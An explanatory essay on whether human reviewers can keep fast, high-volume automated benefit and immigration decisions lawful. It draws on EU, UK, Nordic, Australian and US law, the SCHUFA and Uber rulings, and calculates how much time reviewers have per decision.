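# Whether human oversight can keep fast, high-volume automated government decisions lawful

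## Automated government decisions and what makes them lawful

Governments use software to decide who gets or loses a pension, a student grant or a visa. Most of this software matches records between databases or applies a formula from a statute. A smaller share uses machine learning, in which a program derives its own patterns from past data. The usual safeguard is an official who looks at the software's result and can change it. It is hard to say whether that official can keep the decisions lawful, because a program can issue thousands of them in minutes, while courts judge each one individually against the statute and the person's circumstances.

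In August 2025 Finland moved students from its general housing allowance to a separate supplement, so Kela, the national social insurance institution, had to end the old allowance for all of them. Kela's formal decision on how to do this, *Opiskelijan asumistuen automaattinen lakkauttaminen 1.8.2025 voimaan tulleen lainmuutoksen nojalla* (2025), provided for software to end the payments without anyone weighing individual cases. It included one large run in early July for people who had not yet received a decision by another route. Kela's legal ground was that the cases needed no individual judgement and that people had written the processing rules in advance. That argument is respectable where a statute simply ends an entitlement, but it would have been very weak if the statute had provided that Kela "may" end the allowance.

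For the purposes of oversight, an *automated decision* is a decision about a person in which software produces the outcome, whether or not an official confirms it. Agencies often use the term more narrowly, for decisions with no human input.

### The elements of a lawful decision

Legal systems sort the requirements for a lawful decision under different headings, but the requirements overlap heavily in practice. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains in *AI and Public Law* (2025) that English courts ask whether the decision-maker stayed within the legal power, followed a fair procedure and reached a result within the reasonable range. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, uses the headings legality, fairness, rationality and transparency.

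Mara receives a housing supplement. Under the Act that created it, the director of the benefits agency may stop the supplement if a recipient has, without good reason, failed to report a rise in income within 14 days. The agency's software compares employers' payroll records with what recipients report. In March it finds a payment to Mara that is 900 above her usual wage. Fourteen days later it has received no report from her, so it stops the supplement that night.

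Somebody must have the legal power to do this, and the Act gives it to the director. English courts have long accepted that a minister's officials may act in the minister's name, but Sales warns against assuming that a computer may do the same, or that a power to delegate to a person covers delegation to a program. The problem is slight where software only helps an official decide. Where no human takes part in the individual case, a court may have to ask whether the agency had the power to act in this way. The Commonwealth Ombudsman therefore tells agencies to look for two authorities, one for the decision and one for automating it, and advises that any authorisation should name a post whose holder bears ultimate responsibility. If Mara's Act does not authorise automation, every stop that the software issues could be challenged on that ground.

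The legal test has two parts, a missed deadline and the lack of a good reason for missing it. A programmer who codes only the deadline has in effect written a different law. The software has no field to record that Mara spent the whole fortnight in hospital.

Administrative law also requires decisions to rest on reliable and relevant information. The Commonwealth Ombudsman points out that large automated systems tend to draw data from many sources with little opportunity to verify it. The 900 might be back pay for work that Mara had already reported, or it might belong to another woman with the same name and date of birth. Sales notes that an official who uses a system's output for a purpose it was not meant for may be relying on an irrelevant consideration. If the agency built its payroll flag to pick out files for a phone call, the flag is poor evidence that anyone broke the rules.

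Suppose now that Mara had no good reason. The director *may* still stop the supplement, but does not have to. This is *discretion*, a legal power to choose between outcomes after considering the person's circumstances. The director might continue the payment because Mara would lose her flat without it. The word "may" is one sign of a discretion; the Commonwealth Ombudsman also lists broad standards such as whether somebody is a "fit and proper person". Software that stops every payment meeting the test removes that choice. Lawyers call this fettering a discretion, a fault that predates computers. A general policy is acceptable as long as the authority remains willing to consider unusual cases.

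Sales thinks it may be unlawful to automate a discretionary power with no oversight by the person who holds it, and suggests using AI only as an aid, for instance to flag files for closer human attention. Australian courts have not definitively decided whether a decision-maker must exercise every discretion personally. Until they do, the Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to take independent legal advice before automating discretions.

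Fair procedure would ordinarily require the agency to tell Mara what it believes she did and hear her answer before stopping the money. Stopping it the same night leaves no time for that. A notice is also of little use if she never sees it. In the Finnish housing run, students who had given up paper post were to receive their decisions only through Kela's online service. That is convenient for most people but would not help Mara if she could not log in from hospital.

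Finally, the agency may have to give reasons. English law imposes no general duty to do so, but statutes and the requirements of fairness often create one. If the agency owes Mara reasons, "your circumstances have changed" is very unlikely to be enough. A well-built rule-based system can record which condition a person failed, and Sales counts the audit trail among the advantages of automation, along with consistency across more files than any official could compare. But the designers of a complex machine-learning model may be unable to explain why it scored Mara as it did, and English courts are reluctant to accept new reasons that officials write after the decision.

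### Deciding alone, recommending, and approving in bulk

How much of this falls to a human depends first on what the software does. Some software decides alone. Kela reserves this for matters that it calls "completely indisputable" and excludes machine learning. Its listed uses include adjusting benefit rates when the law changes them, reviewing sickness allowance against an employer's salary data, and cancelling a benefit when the register shows a death. Kela also automatically cancels certain benefits when the recipient does not answer a request for information. This use fits the description less well because, even when it is clear that no answer arrived, the reason may be in dispute.

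Finnish law does not allow full automation of discretionary benefits, which include social assistance, the country's last-resort benefit. Yet Kela's *Toimeentulotuen laskun automaattinen hylkääminen ja päätöksen antaminen* provides for software to reject a claimant's bill for a missed health-care appointment, a fee the benefit never covers. The law and this automated rejection are compatible if discretion belongs to particular questions within a benefit rather than to the benefit as a whole. But someone must then use legal judgement to identify correctly which questions involve discretion before the software runs.

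Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, divides the work differently. According to its *När välfärden blir digital* (2026), it uses automation mainly for approvals where the person meets every condition, while staff handle unusual or complex cases.

Other software only recommends a decision. Mara's file would appear on an official's screen with the proposal "stop", and the official would decide. The legal position is much better, provided the official really does decide. But people tend to accept a computer's output and look less hard for evidence against it, a tendency called *automation bias*. An official may also handle part of a claim while software still produces the result. Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-27* (2025) describes staff completing the tasks in a claim that need manual assessment, after which the claim "progresses for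 an automated outcome".

*Batch approval* is one act by an official that gives effect to many decisions at once. For example, an official opens a list of 4,000 recipients, including Mara, and clicks "confirm". On paper, a human approved every stop. English courts have dealt with a similar problem that didn't involve computers. In a case that Sales cites, the Home Secretary had acted as a "rubber stamp" on other people's advice. The objection was that the person with the power had made no decision of his own, and a single click over 4,000 names is open to the same objection.

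### Where the human stands

Writers on oversight use the phrases human "in", "on" and "over" the loop inconsistently. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose distinguishing human roles causally instead, by asking what would happen if the human did nothing.

If the process cannot produce an effective decision without a person's contribution, that person is a gate. If the decision would go out anyway but the person could have stopped or changed it in time, they are a switch, a monitor with the ability to intervene. A third person reviews decisions after they have taken effect, such as those from last week. For Baum and Laux, this later checker corrects how the system behaves in future but does not alter the decision under review. In public administration, a later check can also lead an agency to reverse the decision and repay the money, but by then Mara may have missed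 her rent.

A gate and a switch can look identical on screen, but only a gate requires the official's approval before release. In the earlier example of the list of 4,000, a day's sick leave delays every letter if none can leave until the official clicks, whereas letters set to leave at midnight unless the official objects will all go out. Batch arrangements can therefore be either gates or switches. Baum and Laux class periodic review before release as monitoring with a delay, since the reviewer can still act before the decisions take effect, but they hold that a mandatory sign-off is a gate "however routine".

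A gate guarantees very little by itself, because an official can approve every result without reading it. Legislatures that require human involvement, and the courts and regulators that apply their statutes, have therefore had to decide how much involvement is enough. *Meaningful human oversight* is review by someone who has the time, information, competence and authority to reach a different result, and who uses them. The *reviewer* is the official who examines the software's result and may change it. The *override rate* is the share of results that reviewers change.

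### Case errors and rule errors

How much a reviewer can achieve depends heavily on the kind of mistake. A *case error* is confined to one file. For example, if the payroll record belongs to the other woman with Mara's name, the agency's rule may still be sound, and the decision on the next file is unaffected. A *rule error* is a mistake in the rule the software applies, such as leaving "without good reason" out of the code, and it makes every decision that depends on it unlawful.

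The error affects every decision, including those that would have come out the same under the correct test. Someone who simply forgot to report a pay rise, for example, might have lost the supplement anyway. That decision can still be unlawful, because courts typically review how the decision-maker reached a decision rather than its merits, and here nobody asked a question that the statute required.

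Suppose the software stops 10,000 supplements in a year, and in 100 of them it has the wrong person's payroll record. Reviewers who open each file and catch nine out of ten of these mix-ups leave only 10 wrongful stops. Now suppose the code also omits the good-reason test. Reviewers who check each result against the same 14-day rule will find that the software applied it correctly in all 10,000 cases. A reviewer who knows the Act might telephone Mara, learn about the hospital and restore her payment, but the other stops will remain, and the software will keep producing new ones until somebody changes the code.

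Some rule errors look like bad data. If the software uses gross pay where the Act refers to net pay, every file will show the wrong income because of a single instruction about which field to use. Faults in machine learning systems can be even harder to locate. Sales observes that bias in an opaque system may be very difficult to detect until the system has made enough decisions for a pattern to appear. A reviewer looking at a single file cannot see that pattern. A *sample audit*, the full re-examination of a selected portion of decisions to estimate how many are unlawful, lets auditors compare many files, but they will also miss a rule error if they test the decisions against the agency's rule instead of the statute.

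A single correction to the code can prevent all later instances of a rule error, but the decisions already issued are harder to put right. According to Sales, courts have no formal process for examining together the cases that share an algorithm, and may face many earlier unlawful decisions when one claimant wins. New rule errors can also arise when the law changes and the software does not. Kela's *Toimintakertomus ja tilinpäätös*, its annual report for 2025, records nearly 30 government bills that changed the content of its benefits that year, some of them altering several benefits at once.

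### How many decisions

Decision volumes are large even in a small country. In 2025 Kela made about 10.1 million decisions on reimbursing medical costs, 2.0 million on basic social assistance and 1.0 million on unemployment benefits. Its published counts for all benefits total roughly 17.4 million, and the system pays 4.77 million people. Services Australia, which runs welfare, child support and health payments, processed 468.5 million claims in the year to June 2024, or about 1.3 million a day. In October 2024 it had more than 600 automated processes, about 95% of them rule-based. Such volumes tend to reduce *review time*, the working time a reviewer can spend on one decision.

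Both sets of figures count all decisions or claims, including those that staff handled. The number that software decided is much harder to find, because agencies often do not publish it, and some do not disclose that they automate decisions at all. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions and found that four of them (17%) disclosed that they did so (*Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*). In Finland, Kela's planned new system will automate about 80% of decisions, according to a February 2026 news item in Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive (2026), a third-party collection of Finnish plain-language news.

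## What the law counts as meaningful human involvement

Suppose Mara's agency changes its process so that the software can only propose stopping a supplement, and an official decides. One afternoon an official named Jonas opens a queue of 500 proposals, including Mara's, and confirms all of them between one o'clock and five, spending about 29 seconds on each. He has the power to refuse any of them.

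Data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom distinguishes decisions made by software alone from decisions in which a person plays a real part. In the EU, the quality of Jonas's review can determine whether the agency may work this way at all, while in the UK it mainly determines which rights Mara has afterwards. Canada's federal government sets the human role before a system launches, based on the system's likely impact.

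### Token review under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice reads this right as a prohibition in principle, so Mara would not have to invoke it. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. A benefits agency will nearly always need legal authorisation, since few people would consent to an automated decision to stop their housing payments.

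Stopping a supplement clearly has legal effects, so the dispute would be about the word "solely" in Article 22. Taken literally, it would let an agency escape the article by paying someone to click "approve" on every decision. European data protection authorities rejected that reading in their 2017 guidelines. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, quotes their requirement that human involvement be meaningful, "not a token review". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

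The court ruling closest to Jonas's afternoon concerns Uber. Drivers challenged decisions that included dismissals, and Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the algorithms' output. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected that defence in April 2023. According to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, the judges overturned the lower court on this point, finding on the facts that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act".

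Jonas would probably fail too. In 29 seconds he can read a name and a figure, but he can't find out whether the payroll record belongs to the right woman or whether the 900 was back pay. Still, courts don't have to treat speed as decisive. If the 500 proposals concerned people recorded as dead in the population register, half a minute might be enough to compare the names and dates of birth, and he would have little else to weigh.

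Uber also received the largest penalty so far for automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the company 824,990,000 euros because its software had deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 over suspected fraud or low ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that had received the drivers' complaint, gives the ground as the "complete absence of human intervention", so the fine doesn't help Jonas determine whether a poor human review would be enough. Uber has appealed and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

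The European Commission wants to loosen Article 22. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws published in November 2025, would rewrite the article as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. A company could then automate a decision even if a human could have made it. The change was still a proposal in August 2026, according to PPC Land's trade-press report *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). For a benefits agency, the change looks small because the Commission would keep the condition that EU or national law authorises the decision.

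### When the recommendation is already the decision

Jonas might also be too late. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) considered SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it cited trade secrecy and added that its customers made the actual decisions.

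The CJEU held that producing the score could itself be the automated decision, because the lender drew "strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman might get no explanation of the logic behind her score, because the credit agency would not owe her one and the bank generally would not have the information to give one.

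When software writes "stop" 500 times and 500 stops follow, its output looks a lot like that low score. Eerste Kamer (2025), a Dutch parliamentary document, interprets the judgment to mean that Article 22 applies where the outcome depends mainly on an automatically generated probability, even if a human takes the final decision. That reading is broad enough to cover Jonas, so showing that he had formal authority over each file would not help the agency.

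It is less certain that the judgment extends to a single agency. The court tied its reasoning to a three-party situation in which one company calculated the score and another used it. Mara's agency runs the software and makes the decision, so it should be able to explain both. The gap would reappear if a supplier had built the software and kept its workings secret. Another difference is that the proposal "stop" comes from a fixed deadline rule, whereas SCHUFA's score was a prediction about a person.

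The judgment also depended on evidence of how banks behaved (commentary in Verfassungsblog, 2023). Jonas's record is ambiguous, because he may have confirmed all 500 proposals without looking at them or because all 500 were right. If a court relied only on the rate of agreement, more accurate software would make it harder for an agency to prove that its officials decide anything. Evidence of what Jonas does when a proposal is wrong would be much more informative.

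Dutch authorities have tried to avoid the problem by limiting what may follow from a computer's selection. In advice on the tax, benefits and customs services, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted automated risk selection without specific legislation if an official then decides, through meaningful intervention, whether anything should happen to the person. The service must also examine the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically. The government told parliament that staff may ask questions or collect information in response to a selection, but that any consequences for the person may follow only after manual handling (Tweede Kamer, 2025).

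This arrangement is good for Mara because a payroll flag would lead to a phone call, and the official would hear about the hospital before deciding. But Jonas could not make 500 such calls in an afternoon.

### What a reviewer needs in practice

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has described the work of human review in more detail than most regulators. Its *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a March consultation draft, covers the people, technology, process and governance around a decision. The authority published its final guidance that July. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) describes the same four-part framework and a requirement that reviewers consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs.

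The draft lists questions for organisations to answer but sets no pass mark. Several would be uncomfortable for Mara's agency, such as whether Jonas can see anything that the software did not use, and whether he may contact Mara, correct the payroll record or add a fact for which the form has no field. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that the decision could still count as solely automated if Jonas has no room to judge what is relevant. He should also understand roughly how the software reaches its results, and the agency should ask whether he could make the decision without it.

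The authority doesn't set a minimum review time, because the right amount depends on the decision. But it considers human intervention less meaningful when the reviewer has less time, and it treats daily quotas as a warning sign. If the agency expects Jonas to clear 500 files a day, his legal power to refuse a proposal has little practical effect.

The reviewer must also feel able to use that power. The draft describes Polish employment offices where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made. Staff feared punishment for errors and rarely went against the algorithm. An Austrian court ruling that the authority cites requires organisations to train and instruct reviewers so that they do not adopt results uncritically.

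The draft also offers a way to resolve the ambiguity in Jonas's 500 confirmations. An organisation can track how often reviewers reject results, as a starting point for further investigation, and can insert deliberately wrong results to see whether reviewers notice. If the agency plants ten files with another person's payroll record and Jonas confirms all ten, it has good reason to doubt the other 490, regardless of its written policy. The authority cautions that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm, so the agency should explain that it is checking the process, not looking for someone to blame.

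### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed for human oversight. High-risk uses include public authorities' use of AI to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits. Under Article 14, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The developer must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

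These duties apply whether the system decides or only recommends, so the agency cannot avoid them by putting Jonas at the end of the process. But they concern whether he is able to oversee the system, and only indirectly what he did with Mara's file. A clear screen, sound training and a working "reject" button would do much to meet Article 14, yet he could still confirm 500 proposals without reading them. The Act requires two people to verify a result separately only for certain biometric identification systems.

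Much government software also falls outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A program that compares payroll figures and counts 14 days would very probably be excluded. The GDPR has no such limit. Article 22 covers a simple formula as well as a neural network, if the formula processes personal data and produces the decision.

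The date from which Article 14 applies is also unsettled. The Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the date for high-risk uses such as benefits. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest. Whether Article 14 binds a benefits agency in late 2026 therefore depends on whether legislators adopted the postponement in time.

### The United Kingdom: fewer safeguards when a human takes part

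The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". UK agencies may now automate significant decisions more freely, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. They still need the power under public law both to make a decision and to automate it.

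Part 5 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, *Data protection and privacy*, adds the word "meaningful" to the statute by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that anyone applying this test must also consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which is automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person such as their reliability or economic situation. If the software had scored Mara as a likely fraudster and Jonas had relied on the score, his involvement would be harder to defend as meaningful.

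The Act sets no minimum review time or override rate. Ministers can partly define meaningful human involvement through secondary legislation, and Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for it. The ICO opened a consultation on its own guidance in March 2026. Its evidence from recruitment suggests that a tool's label is a poor guide to how much humans are involved. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that employers often described their tools as supporting human decisions when there was no meaningful human involvement in practice. If Jonas's agency called its software an "assistant", that label would not show that its officials were meaningfully involved either.

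If a court finds that Jonas's involvement was not meaningful, Article 22C entitles Mara to information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result. If Jonas had reviewed her file properly, she would have none of these rights under Article 22C.

This makes some sense, because the safeguards make up for the missing human, and a person whose case an official has properly considered has less need to demand an official. For some case errors, the official's check is enough. If Jonas checks the date of birth and sees that the payroll record belongs to someone else, Mara doesn't have to explain the mistake to him. But the reasoning works badly for facts that only she knows. A careful official with a complete agency file may still not know that she was in hospital, and a right to make representations would let her tell him.

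To claim the rights in Article 22C, Mara may have to show that Jonas's review was a formality, but the agency holds the evidence, such as how long he had the file open, what his screen displayed and how many proposals he confirmed that afternoon. The right to information about the decision applies only if the agency accepts that it automated the decision, or if somebody proves that it did. The agency also has less work to do if it classes its reviews as meaningful. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

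The question affects large programmes such as the Department for Work and Pensions' automated detection of benefit fraud. The department cites human involvement as a key safeguard there, according to a critical briefing on the legislation in the UK Parliament's collection of bill documents. If that involvement is meaningful, the Article 22C safeguards don't apply. Mara would still have any appeal her benefits statute provides, the general right of access to her data and the protection of ordinary administrative law.

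### The duty to inquire into the system

Part of that administrative law may fill some of the gap. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (December 2026), Huq argued that when officials rely on AI, English law should require a reasonable inquiry into both the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. The argument extends a duty that the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, recognised in a 1976 dispute about schools.

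Voters in Tameside, near Manchester, had elected a council that wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, although the previous council had agreed to replace them. Teachers had threatened not to cooperate with selection, so the education secretary doubted that the new council could complete it in time and ordered it to carry out the old plan. He could do this only if the council was acting unreasonably. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the correct question, and then taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

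Huq argues that the duty to gather information applies to software. If the payroll match picks the wrong person in 1% of cases, about five of Jonas's 500 proposals will be wrong in this way, and if the rate is 20%, about 100 will be. Even a conscientious official who doesn't know whether the rate is nearer 1% or 20% has little basis for deciding how much checking a proposal needs. The argument also covers cases in which human involvement is meaningful and Article 22C therefore gives no protection. Such cases already exist at the Home Office, which has AI tools that summarise asylum cases and search policy for its caseworkers. The Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) examines them under both public law and data protection law.

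Extending the Tameside duty from the facts of one person's case to a system's general performance would be a modest step. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps*, a review of the case law, treats the duty as one possible way to challenge public bodies that fail to collect systemic information.

The weakness is that the courts demand little. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that the choice of what to investigate is mainly the authority's. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. An agency might well meet this standard with one respectable accuracy test, perhaps several years old.

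Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is adequate and suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard is flexible enough, because the more an official relies on the system, the more a rational decision depends on information about its reliability. That is plausible, and it avoids a separate legal test for AI. But such a standard varies so much with context that an agency has little idea beforehand how much testing it needs, and Mara has little idea whether she would win.

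It is also unclear how much Jonas himself would have to know. The only practical way for an agency to inquire at this scale is to test its software once and rely on the results for every file. If that is enough, the duty improves the software he uses but doesn't change how he reviews files. If he must understand the results himself, the agency has to show them to him and give him time to use them. That would be far closer to meaningful human oversight, but much harder to do with 500 files.

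The older duty to inquire into individual facts may help Mara more. Huq cites a 2019 immigration case, *Balajigari*, in which the Court of Appeal reaffirmed that having the relevant information matters more as an authority's discretion widens. The director of Mara's agency "may" stop her supplement, which is a wide discretion, so one can reasonably argue that somebody should find out why she missed the deadline and whether she will lose her flat.

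### Taking a real part in an unlawful decision

If Priya replaces Jonas and spends half an hour on each file, the same 500 proposals take her 250 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. She checks identities, calls employers and rejects 40 proposals because the payroll record is wrong. Her review is clearly more than symbolic, because she has time, authority and a good understanding of the software, and the outcome depends on her.

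Her manual, however, contains the same mistake as the code: it omits the words "without good reason". Under the manual, she must confirm a stop if income rose and no report arrived within 14 days. She applies this rule to the remaining 460 people, so all 460 decisions are open to challenge, including the one about Mara, who was in hospital.

Priya's involvement is meaningful on the usual tests. In the UK, her diligence would even remove the Article 22C right to make representations, which Mara could have used to mention the hospital and expose the missing condition. But a decision can also be lawful with no human involvement. When Kela's software cancels a benefit after the register records a death, whether the decision is lawful depends on the statute and the accuracy of the register, and having an official click "confirm" would add little.

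The Dutch requirement to consider all relevant factors comes closest to closing the gap. A lawyer could argue that Priya failed it, since the Act makes a good reason relevant. But the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests that the organisation may list the important factors for its reviewers, and an agency that misread the Act when it wrote the code could easily repeat the mistake in the list. The authority hopes that reviewers will restore nuance that developers lost when they turned policy into code. Priya might do so if she happened to know the Act better than her manual, but she would correct only one file at a time.

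EU data protection law also requires lawfulness more generally. In SCHUFA, the CJEU stressed that even automated decisions authorised by national law must comply with the GDPR's basic principles, including lawful processing. Mara could try to argue that her agency had no legal basis for using her data to apply a rule that the Act does not contain. That would be a separate claim, and the agency could not rebut it by pointing to Priya's half hour.

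In English law, the more direct challenge comes from Lord Diplock's opening question in *Tameside*, which is whether the decision-maker asked himself the correct question. Priya asked only whether 14 days had passed. The Act also required her to ask why Mara had not reported the money. No accuracy test that compared the software's results with her manual would have revealed that she had not asked the second question.

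## How much time reviewers have when decisions come in bulk

Jonas confirmed 500 stops in an afternoon, while Priya needed nearly seven working weeks for the same number. An agency can work out in advance which kind of review its staffing allows:

reviewer-days = decisions × minutes per review ÷ review minutes in a working day

Suppose the software that stopped Mara's supplement makes 10,000 such decisions in ten minutes. A reviewer spends ten minutes on each and has 360 minutes a day for this work, after breaks, meetings and other duties. Reviewing them all would take 10,000 × 10 ÷ 360, or about 278 reviewer-days, which is 14 working days for a team of twenty.

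The reviewers' workload depends on how often the agency runs the software. One run a year would occupy one or two full-time officials, but a run every working day would need 278 permanently. The software's speed is not in the formula, so a run that took ten days instead of ten minutes would create just as much work. When officials prepared each decision by hand, their working hours limited how many decisions the agency could issue. Automation removes that limit without giving reviewers more hours. At ten minutes each, reviewing the roughly 17.4 million decisions that Kela made in 2025 would occupy about 2,200 reviewers for a year of 220 working days.

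The minutes per review are the hardest number to estimate, because a few difficult files can take up much of the time. If 9,500 of the 10,000 files need five minutes each and the other 500 each need an hour of phone calls, the total is about 215 reviewer-days, and those 500 take nearly two-fifths of it. An agency that plans for five minutes per file will be 76 reviewer-days short, and the shortfall will probably affect the difficult files most. The formula also leaves out waiting time. A reviewer may need only three minutes to write to Mara, but her answer could take a fortnight.

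An agency can also calculate the time per review from the number of reviewers it has. If 20 reviewers must clear the 10,000 stops by the end of one day, each reviewer has 43 seconds per stop.

### Ways to close the gap

An agency without 278 reviewer-days to spare can shorten the reviews, approve decisions in bulk, review only some of them, or hold them back until the reviewers catch up.

At one minute per file, reviewing the 10,000 stops takes only 28 reviewer-days, but the length of a review determines which errors it can catch. In one minute a reviewer can compare two dates of birth. In five she might look through the payroll history and see that the 900 was back pay, and in ten or more she could telephone Mara. A one-minute review may therefore still catch many cases of mistaken identity, but it will almost never reveal that someone was in hospital. Hurried reviewers may also be more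 prone to automation bias.

Batch approval takes the least time, since one click approves 10,000 names as quickly as 100. It is defensible when every case depends on the same facts. In Kela's housing run, the change in the law was the same for every student, so an hour spent checking the rule and how the software selected people would have been more useful than a few seconds on each file. Mara's run is different because the decision under the Act depends on whether each person had a good reason, which an official cannot tell from a list of names. The approving official can check the rule and the method of selection, but does not examine relevant facts that differ between files.

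Many agencies would prefer to have the software flag doubtful cases. Suppose it flags 500 of the 10,000 stops, perhaps because the names match but the addresses do not. Spending ten minutes on each takes 14 reviewer-days, and even an hour on each takes only 83. If the flags are good, this is probably the best use of a small team.

The weakness is that nobody reviews the other 9,500. If 200 of the 10,000 stops are wrong and the flags pick out 120 of them, perfect reviewers would correct all 120, but 80 people would still wrongly lose their supplement. The agency would not learn this from its reviewers' results, which would look excellent. It would have to examine some unflagged decisions, for example through sample audits. The software can also flag errors only by using the data it has, and nothing in the payroll records distinguishes Mara from someone who forgot to report a pay rise.

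The harm from unflagged errors depends on which decisions go through without review. Försäkringskassan mainly automates approvals, so most of its unflagged errors should be payments to people who did not qualify. These errors cost public money, and some recipients may later have to repay it, but they do not suddenly lose the money they need for rent.

If the agency delays the effect of its decisions, it still needs 278 reviewer-days, but Mara keeps her supplement in the meantime. The agency can also write to her on the first day, so that her answer is in the file when a reviewer opens it. If the supplement is 300 a month, a delay of 14 working days would cost at most about 2 million in extra payments across the 10,000 people. The actual cost would be lower because reviewers would let each correct stop take effect once they had checked it. The agency might recover part of the extra payments.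 A new claimant, however, receives nothing while she waits unless the agency pays her provisionally.

Delay works only if the reviewers eventually catch up. Twenty people clear 3,600 files in a five-day week. If the software produces 10,000 stops every week, the queue will keep growing. Managers will then be tempted to let a decision take effect after, say, 30 days even if nobody has opened the file, which would mean that decisions no longer need a reviewer's approval.

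### The American student records of 2025

In spring 2025 the US government terminated the records of thousands of international students after matching their names against a crime database. This was ordinary database matching with human approval, not AI. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported State Department plans to use AI to revoke visas of students* (2025) documents a separate plan to review students' social media accounts with AI.

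The records are in the Student and Exchange Visitor Information System (SEVIS), where universities report whether their international students are enrolled and following the rules. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs it. Most of these students hold F-1 status, which allows them to stay while they study and, for a time, to work in their field afterwards. A visa is a separate document for entering the country, and it can expire while the student's status continues.

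The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025) gives the fullest account of the matching. In *Patel v. Lyons*, Akshar Patel, an information systems student about to graduate, sued the acting director of ICE over the termination of his record. At the hearing on 29 April 2025, Judge Ana Reyes questioned Andre Watson, a senior DHS official whose staff had carried out the matching.

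Watson testified that his staff had run just under 1.3 million names through the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a federal database, in batches. This produced more than 16,000 hits. Staff then checked whether each hit and the matching student record belonged to the same person, which left just over 6,400. Between 10 and 20 federal employees did this work over two to three weeks, with help from contractors. At the end of each day they put the finished matches into spreadsheets and referred them to the State Department, which issues visas.

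One of those spreadsheets held 735 names, including Patel's. Watson sent it at 4:58 pm on 1 April, and the State Department replied at 3:35 pm the next day with the names in two groups. It asked how DHS wanted it to prioritise revoking the visas of students who had valid ones, and it asked DHS to terminate the SEVIS status of students who didn't. At 3:50 pm a DHS division chief ordered staff to terminate everyone's SEVIS status.

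Fifteen minutes for 735 names is about 1.2 seconds per name, even if the chief opened the email the moment it arrived and did nothing else. The order also went further than the State Department's request. When Reyes pointed out that the department had not asked for terminations in the first group, Watson agreed that he could not see an instruction to terminate in the email.

Still, the 1.2 seconds covers only the final approval. A manager may reasonably sign a long list quickly if competent people have already examined every name on it, so what the staff did in the preceding weeks matters a good deal.

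### What the staff checked

Watson's figures allow a rough estimate of how long the employees had to check each match. If they worked five-day weeks, spent 360 minutes a day only on checking, and received no help, ten people over two weeks would have had 36,000 minutes, and 20 people over three weeks would have had 108,000. That is between two and seven minutes for each of the 16,000 hits. If most of the time went on the 6,400 matches that survived, each of those received between about six and 17 minutes. Running the batches must have taken some of these hours, and the contractors added others. Even if the employees spent only half their time on checking, they had one to three minutes for each of the original hits.

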